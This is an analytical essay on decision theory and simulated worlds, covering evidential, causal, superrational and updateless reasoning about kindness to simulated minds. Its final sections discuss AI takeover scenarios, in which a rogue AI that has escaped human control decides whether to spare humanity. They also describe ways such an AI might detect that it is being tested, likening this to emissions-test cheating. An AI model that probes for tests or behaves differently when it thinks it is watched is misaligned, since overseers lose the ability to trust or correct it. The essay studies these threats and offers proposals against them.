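He concedes that the case is most compelling when your copy always does what you do, whatever your reason. With a looser correlation, it feels less like control. Timing can also weaken the correlation. If a light shows you that your copy has already chosen, and your copy saw no such light when it chose, the two of you have received different inputs and may reason differently. This worry is less serious in a chain of simulations, because everyone who suspects they have simulators can assume those simulators have already chosen. Our simulators, if they didn't know their own level, were in the same position when they chose.

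### What each side has to accept

Causal theorists have to accept that a perfect copy of themselves, facing the same choice, gives them no reason to cooperate. They also have to accept that a long chain of civilisations that reason the same way, care only about themselves and expect no rewards will be unkind at every level. Each civilisation keeps the 5 it would have given up by being kind, and every simulated one misses out on the 1,000 it would have gained from kind simulators. A causal theorist can answer that this is a familiar kind of misfortune. Fishermen who empty a lake may all wish that everyone had held back, even if no single fisherman would have saved the fish by doing so.

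Evidential theorists have to accept that we can have a reason to make a sacrifice for something that was settled before our world began, even if a friend who knows all the facts would advise against it. They also have to explain how this differs from superstition. Carlsmith discusses the case of someone who wakes up with no working clock and wonders whether to run to work. Most people who run to work are already late, but it would be absurd to walk in the hope of being on time. Evidential theorists can agree, because many of those runners run because they know they are late, while someone who doesn't know the time learns nothing new about it from running.

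This defence also limits the argument for kindness. If we already know that we are compassionate, and compassion is what makes civilisations kind, then treating simulated minds well gives us little further evidence about our simulators. We have to estimate both probabilities in the formula given everything we know about our own motives. Our choices can still be evidence when we haven't yet made up our minds, for example about whether to make a real sacrifice because of this argument.

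The evidential reason for kindness would also disappear if our simulators convincingly told us how they had decided to treat us. Our kindness would no longer be evidence about that decision, so an evidential decision theorist who had been kind only for this reason would stop. Carlsmith doesn't endorse evidential decision theory without qualification. He suspects that an attractive version would have to follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to before you learned certain things, but he is unsure which things you should pretend not to know.

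People also disagree about which correlations should count. Simulators might have decided as we do because they reasoned as we do, which makes them a little like the twins. But they also made us, and kind simulators might have chosen to fill their world with kind people. Our kindness would then be evidence of theirs, just as smoking is evidence of the gene in the standard objection to evidential decision theory. Someone who fully accepts the theory counts both correlations. People who would cooperate with a twin but keep smoking count only the one from shared reasoning. In the worked example, if half of the two-point difference comes from the simulators' design, these people are left with one point, and their gain falls from 1 to −2.

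Carlsmith cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31% favoured taking both of Newcomb's boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer. Someone who can't decide between evidential and causal decision theory might weight the gain under each theory by her confidence in that theory, assuming that both measure gains on the same scale. In the example with a difference of two points, kindness gains 1 under the evidential theory and loses 5 under the causal theory, so she would have to be more than 83% confident in the evidential theory for kindness to be the better choice. If the difference were ten points, the evidential gain would be 25, and 17% confidence would be enough.

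## How building simulations changes the odds of living in one

The calculations in the last section held the chance of living in a simulation fixed, but our choices might be evidence about that chance. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that if we created ancestor-simulations, that would be "strong evidence" against his first two propositions, both of which imply that almost nobody runs such simulations. We would then be left with the third and have to conclude that we live in a simulation.

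For Bostrom this was a point about what to believe. Evidential decision theorists can also treat it as a reason to act, as Almond did alongside his argument for kindness. If building simulations is a sign that we live in one, and building kind ones is a sign that we live in a kind one, then people who want to live in a kind simulation have a reason to build kind ones.

Suppose base-level civilisations like ours either nearly always run 1,000 simulations each or nearly never run any, and we think the two possibilities equally likely. If they do run them, 1,000 of every 1,001 civilisations like ours are simulated. Our credence that we live in a simulation is then 0.5 × 1,000/1,001, or about 0.50. Now suppose we decide to build simulations ourselves, and we think this decision is nine times as likely if civilisations like ours usually build them. Our credence that they do rises from 0.5 to 0.9,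 and our credence that we live in a simulation rises to about 0.90. If we had thought ourselves equally likely to decide either way, a decision not to build would instead have lowered our credence that we live in one to about 0.10.

Our decision about whether to build simulations affects the odds that we live in one only because it is a sample of what civilisations like ours do. We don't live in any of the simulations we build, so they don't directly change those odds.

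The same reasoning applies to kindness. Suppose we initially think half of all simulations are kind, and deciding to build kind ones would raise our estimate to 70%. Our credence that we live in a kind simulation would rise from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Our credence that we live in an unkind one would also rise slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27, because our credence that we live in any simulation would rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

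### Two rules for self-locating belief

These figures depend on a rule that is open to dispute. In the example, we gave the two possibilities even odds before considering where in each universe we might be, so the number of people in a universe did not affect how likely it was. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for universes that contain many observers like us.

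Philosophers disagree about the same thing in a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they wake her once, and if it lands tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory in between. Some say that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be a half, since she always knew she would wake. Others say it should be a third, since only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

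In our example, the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds that civilisations build simulations by 1,001, because there are 1,001 times as many civilisations like ours if they do as if they don't. Our credence that we live in a simulation is then 1,000/1,002 before we decide whether to build simulations ourselves, and our decision barely changes it.

| Credence that we live in a simulation | Before deciding | After deciding to build | After deciding not to build |
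|---|---|---|---|
| Number of observers ignored | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Universes with more observers like us count for more | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.990 |

Whether we build simulations changes our credence that we live in one by less than one percentage point under the self-indication assumption, and by 80 points under the other rule. Under the self-indication assumption, a decision not to build would lower that credence to a half only if the decision were about a thousand times more likely in a universe without simulations than in one with them.

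Both rules have odd consequences. If we ignore the number of observers and then learn that we live at the base level, we should become about 99.9% confident that civilisations like ours don't run simulations, even though we have learned nothing about their technology or what they want. If we adopt the self-indication assumption, we should be nearly certain, even without any astronomical evidence, of any otherwise plausible theory that gives the universe a trillion times as many people like us as its rivals do.

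Thomas gets the higher figure without relying on that assumption. His method starts by supposing that we are *not* simulated. If the odds are even on that supposition, his weights are 1,000 for being simulated and 2 for being original, which again gives a probability of 0.998. The result therefore depends heavily on whether "even odds" describes our view of the universe as a whole or our view of it supposing that we live at the base level. Thomas's reading seems more natural, because our evidence about computers and human motives is most trustworthy if we aren't simulated. On that reading, our decision about building simulations has little effect on the odds that we live in one.

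### Deciding to build and succeeding

In the first version of his paper, in 2021, Thomas urged caution about inferring that we live in a simulation from the fact that we run many. In the published version, he claims to refute the view that running them *must* raise the odds that we live in one. His objection, which he credits to P. J. Lewis, is that most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations of their own. Finding some in our world could therefore be evidence that we live at the base level.

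In the chain of 10,101 worlds described earlier, only the base and the 100 worlds one level down contain simulations. Someone who knows this starts with odds of 10,100 to 1 in favor of being simulated. If he then finds simulations running in his own world, the odds drop to 100 to 1.

Bostrom's remark concerns people who don't know the layout. Suppose they give even odds to this chain and a universe with no simulations. If they ignore the number of observers, finding simulations in their world raises their credence that they are simulated, as Bostrom said it would, from 0.50 to 0.99. If they use the self-indication assumption, the same discovery lowers it from 0.9998 to 0.99. If the chain has only one simulated level, anyone who finds real simulations running in his world knows he lives at the base.

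Adding more levels doesn't remove the problem. Every simulated world has exactly one world that runs it, so if each civilisation that runs simulations runs 100 of them, only about one world in 100 can be running any, however long the chain is. (Thomas adds that we might only seem to find simulations. The computers in a laboratory may "bleep and bloop" without anyone living inside.)

The evidential argument is stronger if it relies on the decision to build. People in every simulated world might reach that decision, even if their simulators stop them from carrying it out. But then a civilisation that wants to remain confident it is simulated should hope its own simulations fail to start.

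### Is it good news to be simulated?

Becoming more confident that we live in a simulation is good news only if we expect simulated life to be better than life at the base level. Suppose that living in a kind simulation is 100 better than living at the base level, and living in an unkind one is 100 worse. In the example above, building kind simulations is then worth 63 − 27 = 36, leaving out the cost of building them. But if only 40% of simulations are kind, even after we take our own decision into account, building is worth 0.9 × (40 − 60) = −18. Not building is worth at least −10, even if every simulator is unkind, because our credence that we are simulated would be only 10%. So a pessimist about simulators, who had as much reason to be kind as an optimist when the number of simulations was fixed in the last section, has a reason to build none when the number can vary.

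Simulators may also shut down worlds that start running simulations. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. The real Margaret would find the results immensely rewarding, so Greene assigns running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is real and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it has a value of 0 in either case.

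The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the real one, so Margaret should expect them all to make the same choice. If she decides to run a million simulations, the chance that she is real is about one in a million, and running the program has an expected value of almost −1. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore not run it.

Under causal decision theory, the option that looks better changes as she deliberates. The more confident she becomes that she will run the program, the more confident she should be that she is simulated and that running it will kill her. As she leans towards not running it, she becomes more confident that she is real and that running it would be harmless. Greene reports that some causal theorists think their theory recommends neither option, though his own intuition is that running the program is irrational.

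Margaret can also infer, before she finishes the program, that nobody is simulating her if she expects to refuse to run it for reasons that would persuade the real Margaret equally well. Greene takes this as a reason to doubt that our own world is a simulation, since other civilisations may fear termination as much as we should. He compares the hopeful reply that simulators might move us to a paradise when they end our world to "speculative theology".

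### A game with a thousand copies

Margaret's refusal seems sensible because she wants to avoid being terminated. *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a 2014 LessWrong post by the user pallas, presents a choice without that danger. A woman can press "sim" or "not sim". If she presses "sim", a computer creates 1,000 copies of her. Each copy faces what looks like the same choice, but her buttons create nobody. The original gets $10 for "sim" and $9 for "not sim", while a copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim". Each player cares only about her own payout and doesn't know whether she is the original.

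Whether she is the original or a copy, the player gets a dollar more by pressing "sim", so a causal decision theorist presses it. But all the players choose alike. If she presses "sim", she is almost certainly a copy, and she can expect (10 + 1,000 × 2)/1,001, or about $2.01. If she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she must be the original and gets $9. An evidential decision theorist therefore presses "not sim". The post also asks whether the player would get to choose what year it is if the computer would run the copies a year later.

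One reader compared this sort of reasoning to destroying the evidence for global warming so that everyone will predict a lower chance of catastrophe. Another explained that erasing the evidence from everyone's mind would change what people expect but not the climate, and that pressing "sim" likewise changes what the player should believe about herself without making her worse off. The objection has force because pressing "sim" gives the original an extra dollar, and the copies would not otherwise exist.

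Stuart Armstrong argues that a few principles can settle many puzzles of this kind once the decision problem is fully specified. The specification matters in this game because players who wanted the largest total payout would press "sim" ($2,010 versus $9), while players who wanted the highest average payout would press "not sim" ($9 versus $2.01). Caring only about yourself doesn't determine which to maximize when the choice affects how many people could be asking who they are.

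### Simulations with an afterlife

A reader of the 2014 post had been thinking about a real-life version and wondered whether we should commit ourselves to running ancestor-simulations whose inhabitants go on to a pleasant afterlife when they appear to die. Doing so would arguably raise our own chance of having such an afterlife. The reader was "pretty sure" that something was wrong with the argument but couldn't say what.

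A fuller proposal, posted on LessWrong in 2015, was to simulate new people rather than recreate particular dead ones. The new people would live through a world like ours and then move, intact, to a very long but finite afterlife with everyone who had died before them. The more of these simulations we built, the more confident we could be that we and our dead relatives were already in one.

The author thought this would appeal most to people who take one box in Newcomb's problem, but people who take both boxes could also draw some comfort from it. If they see a determined minority working to build such simulations, they have evidence that a similar minority may have succeeded in a world one level above ours. This inference needs no unusual decision theory because it concerns only what to believe about other people's efforts.

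The author made up some figures to show how credence might grow. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance they are simulated after hearing the simulation argument might go to 4% on seeing people raise money for the project, 50% when the simulations start running, and 95% if 99% of them produce simulations of their own. The last step is impossible in a finite chain where each civilisation that runs simulations runs many of them, for the reason given above.

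Readers raised several objections:

- One said that if our world isn't simulated, nothing we do can make it so, and if it is, we can't make it any more so. Another answered that a society's decisions can still be evidence of what societies like it tend to do, though he thought that enthusiasm for the proposal would justify at most a tiny increase in credence.
- The starting credence may be minute, in which case multiplying it by ten leaves it minute.
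- If the afterlives are much longer than the lives before them, we should expect to be in one already.

A reader of the 2014 post had already made a moral objection to the earlier version. Simulated people are evidence about our own position only if their world looks like ours, so the builders would have to include our diseases and bereavements. That seems cruel when they could start people in the pleasant afterlife. The reader who had suggested the idea called this by far the strongest argument against it, but pointed out that it doesn't affect the decision theory. The objection does count heavily against calling the project kind. A long afterlife might compensate people for their suffering, but the builders would have made them suffer for the builders' own peace of mind.

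### Escaping a misfortune by simulating oneself

Another reader of the 2015 proposal applied it to a smaller problem. In the example, you live in a future with enormous computing power, and you know you will lose your job tomorrow unless a quantum event with a 1-in-1,000 chance prevents it. So tonight you run millions of simulations of the current world, including you, and make the event happen in all of them. You are then almost certainly in one of the simulations, so you can expect to keep your job.

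With a million simulations, your credence that you will lose your job falls from 99.9% to about one in a million. This is reasonable as a belief. Bostrom defends his indifference principle partly by pointing out that if nearly everyone is simulated and everyone bets in line with the principle, nearly everyone wins. If all 1,000,001 people in your position tonight bet that they will keep their jobs, at least a million will win.

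But the plan doesn't change the original person's chance of losing her job. It only adds a million simulated people who will keep theirs. The weakness is easier to see if she waits until tomorrow night to run the simulations. By then she has lost her job, so she knows she is the original and has nothing to gain by paying for them. If she can foresee that she will back out, the plan gives her no comfort tonight. For it to comfort her, she would have to be someone who keeps to a policy even after learning that she is the one who loses by it, as updateless reasoning recommends.

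Building kind simulations to raise one's chance of living in a kind simulation has the same flaw. If all civilisations like ours did it, there would be many more simulated people with good prospects, but nobody at the base level would gain, and simulators would not improve their treatment of anyone who was going to exist anyway. People who think the job plan achieves nothing for the person who carries it out should think the same of the afterlife proposal.

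The case doesn't count against being kind to minds that somebody will simulate anyway. Suppose a million simulations of you will run tonight whatever anyone decides, and the original chooses only whether the lucky event happens in them. You might be one of the million, and the original reasons as you do. If you choose the lucky event, that is evidence that she chose it too, and that people who exist either way will keep their jobs because of her choice. This is much closer to the case of the deterministic twins.

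In the earlier example, our credence that we live in a kind simulation rose by 38 points, from 0.25 to 0.63. If our credence that we are simulated at all had stayed at 0.5, our credence in a kind simulation would have risen only to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. So 10 of the 38 points come from simulations being kinder and 28 from there being more of them, and the lucky-event case gives us reason to disregard the 28. A strict evidential theorist could still count all 38, since she wants to know only how her own life is likely to go, but she would then have to accept that she could escape almost any misfortune by buying enough computing power.

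## Cooperation between levels that cannot communicate

The evidential argument treats our kindness as a sign of how our simulators behave, but our kindness can also be seen as our half of a bargain. We treat the minds one level down well, our simulators treat us well, and nearly everyone does better than if nobody were kind, even though no one negotiates with another level. Decision theorists call this kind of cooperation superrationality or acausal trade, and superrationality fits a chain of simulations much better.

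### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a game he set up with 20 friends for a 1983 magazine column. Each friend had to answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and the answer counted as a move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other 19. Two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each friend would therefore earn $57 (19 × $3) if everyone cooperated, but only $19 if everyone defected.

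Hofstadter thought that rational players should cooperate. If reasoning can settle the question, every rational player will reach the same answer, so they will get either $57 each or $19 each. He compares the players to two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 and both get 39 without influencing each other. If one of them first writes 49 and then corrects it, her correction doesn't change the other child's paper, but she should change her mind about what the other child wrote. Hofstadter called players superrational if they count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on it, and so on.

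But fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. He complained that some of the six had cooperated "for the wrong reasons". One of them admitted that he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

### Why simulators have nothing to buy

Acausal trade is supposed to work between agents that have much less in common. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Acausal trade*, they may not even have direct evidence of each other's existence. In its example, one agent values time and the other values space. If the agent that values time is in a world with plenty of space, it can do little for itself there, so it uses the space to benefit the other agent, expecting the other to do the same for it in a world with plenty of time.

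Prediction takes the place of a contract, because an agent that planned to accept the favour and give nothing back would get nothing if its partner foresaw the plan. Oesterheld's 2017 paper *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* points out that this can lead to an infinite regress. If each agent cooperates only when the other does, the first has to predict the second, which has to predict the first, and so on. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes avoid this problem. Superrational players don't face it, because they know they are similar and don't have to model each other in detail.

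Better prediction would not turn kindness to simulated minds into a trade, because in a trade each side must give the other something. According to the LessWrong entry, the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger. Simulators can give their simulated people almost anything, but those people control only what happens on the simulators' own machines. Our kindness to the minds we simulate gives our simulators nothing, and those minds usually have nothing to give us either.

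There may be exceptions. The forum post *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?* suggests that our simulators might want to trade with us. Suppose a powerful agent wants a favour from another agent in an unreachable part of the universe. It could simulate the other agent to find out whether that agent would do the favour. If the other agent likes being simulated, the simulation might also be its reward. The post cites a 2012 talk by Jaan Tallinn, who suggested that superintelligent machines might look for one another by simulating whole histories. They would spend most of their effort on times like ours, just before such machines appear.

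A reader of the post doubted that humanity would value being run as an unconnected copy, and saw no reason for two such different agents to expect each other to cooperate. Even if the trade worked, the simulators would reward whatever they happened to want, which would include kindness to simulated minds only if someone wanted it. People who promised to reward powerful agents for such kindness might want it.

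### Help that only goes down

Oesterheld's main argument concerns distant civilisations in a very large universe, some of which probably reason as we do but have different values. If we promote their values when doing so takes little from our own goals, we have evidence that they do the same for ours. The argument can work even if our choice is only weakly correlated with any one civilisation's, because there are so many of them. If our cooperating is evidence that each of a billion civilisations is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more of them to do so.

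People who want good treatment from their own simulators can't rely on such numbers, because only one civilisation runs their world. They gain only a 1% increase in the chance that it is kind.

Another part of his argument does apply to simulations. He claims that superrational cooperation doesn't require the people you help to be able to help you, and illustrates this with two games. In the first, six people stand in a circle, and each can either give $5 to the next person or keep $2. If they play many times, ordinary self-interest might lead them to give, since a gift can eventually come back to the giver. In the second game, which he calls the donation ladder, the players form a long line, so the first player can't receive help and the last has nobody to help. Gifts never come back, so repeating the game gives self-interested players no reason to give.

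But suppose the players on the ladder reason alike and don't know their places. Since the ladder is long, each probably has someone before her. If she gives, that person probably gives too, so she can expect about $5. If she keeps her $2, she can expect only that. Oesterheld lists simulators and simulated people among the real cases with this structure. He also lists an advanced civilisation that meets a primitive one and could destroy it for its resources. If civilisations don't know whether a stronger one exists, their leaders have a reason to spare weaker ones. He adds that civilisations might even hide from one another to preserve this uncertainty.

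Oesterheld also sets a limit on whom to help, and it fits badly with kindness. Superrational cooperation gives you no reason to help anyone who doesn't reason superrationally, such as young children, animals or a committed causal decision theorist. If you leave them out, other superrational agents may do the same, but you lose nothing, because you reason superrationally and so aren't among those they leave out. Oesterheld cares about all of them anyway, but for moral reasons. A simulator who helped others only for the sake of superrational cooperation could let simulated children suffer. Such a simulator might let us suffer too, since most of Hofstadter's friends would not have counted as superrational.

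### A chain of four levels

In a simple example, the base level simulates a second level, the second simulates a third, and the third simulates a fourth, which simulates nobody. Each of the first three levels can give up 1 unit to make the level it simulates 5 units better off.

| Level | All three are kind | All but the base are kind | Nobody is kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | +4 | −1 | 0 |
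| Third | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Fourth | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Average of the top three | +2.33 | +1 | 0 |

If the top three levels are all kind, the base gives up 1 and receives nothing. The second and third levels each give up 1 and receive 5, and the fourth receives 5 and gives up nothing. People who know only that they are at one of the top three levels can expect (−1 + 4 + 4)/3, or about 2.3, if everyone in their position is kind, and 0 if nobody is.

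That calculation assumes that all three levels choose alike. Suppose instead that the correlation is looser, and that our being kind raises the probability that our simulators, if we have any, are kind by d. Two of the three levels that face the choice have simulators, so the expected gain from kindness is 2/3 × 5 × d − 1, which is positive only if d is above 0.3. Our choice would be such strong evidence about our simulators' choice only if they were quite similar to us.

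If everyone knows their level and keeps reasoning from that knowledge, each level in turn stops being kind, starting at the base and moving down, as in the causal version. Oesterheld describes the same collapse on his ladder, where the player in position 42 defects only because she has worked out what the 41 players before her will do. He suggests that players far down the line might do better if they did not think about it.

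Hofstadter's argument doesn't cover this case, because it requires everyone to be in the same position. Fourny (2017) showed that superrational choices in symmetric games satisfy individual rationality, which usually means that no player ends up with less than she could have guaranteed herself. When levels are known, universal kindness fails that condition, because the base ends up with −1 and could have guaranteed itself 0.

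People at the base could never be certain that they are there, but they might become fairly confident. Suppose they are sure that any simulators they have will choose as they do. The expected value of kindness is then 5 times their credence that they have simulators, minus 1, which is negative when that credence is below 20%. At 10%, it is −0.5. Many people today would put their credence that low, so they would need some other reason to be kind.

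### Choosing a policy before learning one's level

Updateless reasoning, which judges policies as if one did not yet know one's position, could supply that reason. Oesterheld explains it with a case called counterfactual mugging. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays, since that is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average. An updateless reasoner therefore pays when the coin lands tails, even though paying at that point gains them nothing.

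Learning that you live at the base level is like seeing the coin land tails. In the four-level chain, for people who don't yet know their level, a policy of being kind whatever they learn is worth 2.33 on average. Being kind unless they learn that they are at the base is worth only 1, because the second level then loses 1 and gets nothing from the base. They would therefore choose the first policy. Under updateless reasoning, they should stick to it even if they later discover that they are at the base and will lose 1 by being kind.

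*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a general argument for choosing policies in this way. It credits Dai with updateless decision theory, which dates from 2009 and is built on this argument. A policy specifies an act for each possible observation. Someone who chooses a policy can always copy someone who waits for the observation and then picks the best act. The reverse isn't true, so whenever the two methods disagree, the person who chooses a policy does better.

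Functional decision theory is closely related. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and tell the agent to ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If our simulators decide by the same function as we do, its output settles their choice as well as ours, much as the rules of division settle what two schoolchildren write when they work the same problem. An agent following the theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem but doesn't quit harmless smoking to get good news about its genes.

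A civilisation at the base needs two separate ideas to conclude that it should be kind. It has to judge policies without using what it knows about its own position, and it has to count non-causal links between choices. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats these as independent questions, so evidential, causal and functional theories each come in an updateless form and a form that uses new information. On its classification, an updateless causal theorist still defects in a prisoner's dilemma where updateless evidential and functional theorists cooperate. She would also be unkind in the chain, since her choice of policy doesn't cause her simulators to adopt the same one. Functional reasoning without the updateless part would also fail to support kindness at the base, because people who know that they have no simulators have nobody above them whose choice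 could match their own.

### Acting against what one knows

The obvious objection is that this requires people to ignore what they know. A civilisation that has learned it is at the base can get 0 or −1, and if it reasons updatelessly, it will choose −1. We have stipulated that this choice has no hidden benefit. One might say that being rational requires, at a minimum, taking the better of two outcomes when you know exactly what both are.

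Defenders reply that people who always do this can end up worse off. Their standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in a desert. A selfish driver who is very good at reading people will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. Once she is in town, she has no reason to pay, because she is safe and he can't force her. But if she is the kind of person who wouldn't pay, he leaves her in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theorists do better here than both causal and evidential ones.

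This reply is less convincing for the base level. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is someone who pays, so she got something for her money. A civilisation at the base gets nothing for being kind, and would have got nothing under any other policy. The general argument for choosing policies shows that a good policy does better on average, judged before anyone knows their position. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the objection is that people who know their position have no reason to care about that average.

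The reply works better for people who are still uncertain about their level. Oesterheld defends updateless reasoning mainly by arguing that we would want to commit ourselves before the information arrives. We don't know our level today, so we could resolve now to be kind even if we later find strong evidence that nobody is simulating us. If our simulators reason as we do, our resolution is evidence that they made it too, and theirs matters most if they are at the base. A civilisation that had always known it was at the base would never have had a reason to make such a resolution, and it is hard to see why it should act as though it had.

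People who accept updateless reasoning have no agreed rule for how much knowledge to set aside. The choice makes little difference in the four-level chain. If people also set aside the fact that they can run simulations, they might also be at the fourth level, and the value of universal kindness rises from 2.33 to (−1 + 4 + 4 + 5)/4 = 3.

The number of worlds each civilisation runs makes a large difference. Suppose each civilisation at the top three levels runs ten, and kindness to each world still takes 1 from the simulator and gives 5 to the simulated civilisation. There are then 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 civilisations that run simulations and 1,000 that don't. A civilisation that runs simulations gives up 10 to be kind to all ten worlds and receives at most 5. If it sets aside only its knowledge of its level, it should expect to lose about 5 and reject the policy. But if it also sets aside its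 knowledge that it can run simulations, it could be any of the 1,111 civilisations, and it should expect to gain (1,110 × 5 − 1,110 × 1)/1,111, or about 4.

People today are in that wider state of ignorance because they don't know whether they will ever be able to run simulations. Given these numbers, they have a reason to commit to kindness now, but they will have a reason to regret that commitment if they ever run ten worlds.

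## Promising to simulate powerful agents and reward the kind ones

Several writers have suggested that a civilisation that may one day run simulations could promise now to reward kindness in them. It would simulate agents who believe that nobody can stop them, watch how they treat the weak, and reward those who spare them. Any agent that really had such power and knew of the promise would have to consider that it might be in one of these tests.

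In these proposals, the powerful agent is an AI that has escaped human control and is deciding whether to let humans live. The same reasoning could apply to people deciding how to treat the minds they simulate.

### Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson posted the idea to the SL4 mailing list in 2007. He imagined two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and things go well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to calculate some quantity, C, to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect.

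Nelson's promise applies to the first future. In 2050 he will ask the friendly AI to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead, with the same beliefs and observations, and run it until it thinks it is about to decide humanity's fate. If the copy goes ahead, he will switch it off before it finishes C. If it rewrites itself to be friendly, he will let it finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read the whole internet, including the promise, and could not be sure it wasn't the copy.

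Nelson soon found a precedent in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concludes, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not have surrendered.

One LessWrong reader objected that a rogue AI could alter its own mind before looking at the outside world, so that it could no longer understand such promises. Another worked out when this would benefit the AI. Suppose it has a 99% chance of finishing its calculation if it uses the whole Earth and a 95% chance if it spares humanity. If it alters its mind, it can finish only if it is the original and not a simulated copy, so the alteration is better only if the AI is more than about 96% sure that it is the original (0.95/0.99).

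Nelson thought his plan would probably fail but was worth attempting given the stakes. He also offered an "Open Promise", under which people would later ask a wise AI which promise they should have made, and then keep that one, provided it used no more than about one part in 100,000 of their resources. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, written for AIs to read, takes up Nelson's idea. It argues that the AI reading it is probably in a simulation that has an unknown number of levels and tests the AI's benevolence towards humans.

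### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi proposed a more generous version on LessWrong in 2024. If humans build a superintelligent AI that shares their values and settle a large part of the universe, Matolcsi wants them to use a small fraction of it to simulate many societies that lose control of an AI. To pass the test, a simulated AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave humans unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. An AI that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

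Now consider an AI that has taken over a world and doesn't know whether it is in a test. If it is at the base level, sparing humans means giving up one planet, the Earth. If it is in a test, sparing them gains it 10. Let p be its credence that it is in a test, and suppose for now that it is otherwise at the base level. Sparing humans is worthwhile if

10 × p − 1 × (1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be greater than 1/11, or about 9%. At even odds, the AI can expect to gain 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 planets. At 5% it can expect to lose 0.45, and the reward would have to exceed 19 planets to change its mind.

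The AI might also be in a simulation whose owners reward nothing. If it cares only about planets outside simulations, being kind there makes no difference to it. For kindness to be worthwhile, an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of being simulated would need to believe that more than a tenth of simulators are running Matolcsi's test. If it puts that chance at only 20%, the required share rises to 40%.

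Sparing humans may also mean giving up more than one planet. An AI that has to keep the Earth habitable might take longer to start settling space, and some galaxies will move out of reach while it waits. Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe from a year's delay. That is far more than 10 planets, but he thinks enough people would be willing to give that much.

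In Matolcsi's plan, the simulators have a reason to reward kind AIs that was missing from the causal version. They want to save people like themselves in worlds where an AI has taken over, and those AIs will spare humans only if they expect simulators to reward them for it. The practice can therefore begin without Bostrom's virtuous circle. The AI needs no unusual decision theory, because if it is in a simulated test, sparing humans will cause it to receive the planets. The simulators do need one, because nothing they do can affect an AI in another world. Matolcsi accepts that his plan amounts to acausal trade.

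### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, who helped formulate functional decision theory, argued in 2022 that such decision theories give humans no reason to expect generosity from a powerful AI. An agent that follows them cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, such an agent defects, because the rock will cooperate whatever the agent does.

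Soares thinks that people who release an AI in the hope that it will share the universe with them are much like the rock. They can't read its mind well enough to release it only if it would share, so the AI loses nothing by keeping everything. People who could read its mind that well could probably build a benevolent AI, so they wouldn't need to bargain with a selfish one.

He also considered whether an AI might spare humans because it suspected that it was in a simulation. He saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward it for sparing humans rather than for pursuing its own goals well or filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that successful descendants of humans are among those most likely to simulate this period of history, and that some humans have now said publicly what they would reward.

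Soares pointed out that humans can't motivate an AI to share by returning part of what it gives them. An AI that could take the whole universe would end up with only 51% if it gave humans half and they later returned 1% of the universe. Matolcsi's plan avoids this because the planets promised to the AI come from worlds in which humans stayed in control.

Soares also expects a capable agent to ignore threats, because giving in to people who simulate it in order to hurt it would encourage more people to try. Nelson's promise to switch off the copy comes close to such a threat. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists, as one possible failure, an AI that regards the plan as coercion and either ignores it or retaliates. Matolcsi tries to make sure that even an AI that fails his test is better off for having been simulated.

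After a long exchange about the newer proposal, Soares conceded that AIs should be willing to accept such offers if the simulations are convincing. He had earlier doubted that simulations could be convincing. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, so an AI might find out whether it is in a simulation by solving a problem that only an enormous computer could solve. It might also make brilliant trades on the stock market and check whether prices react as they would with millions of real people trading.

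A reader of Nelson's proposal made a similar point by citing car makers whose engine software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI that could recognise tests would likewise be kind only during tests. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to commit itself before investigating whether it is being tested, and would fail any AI that investigates first.

### The price of the promise

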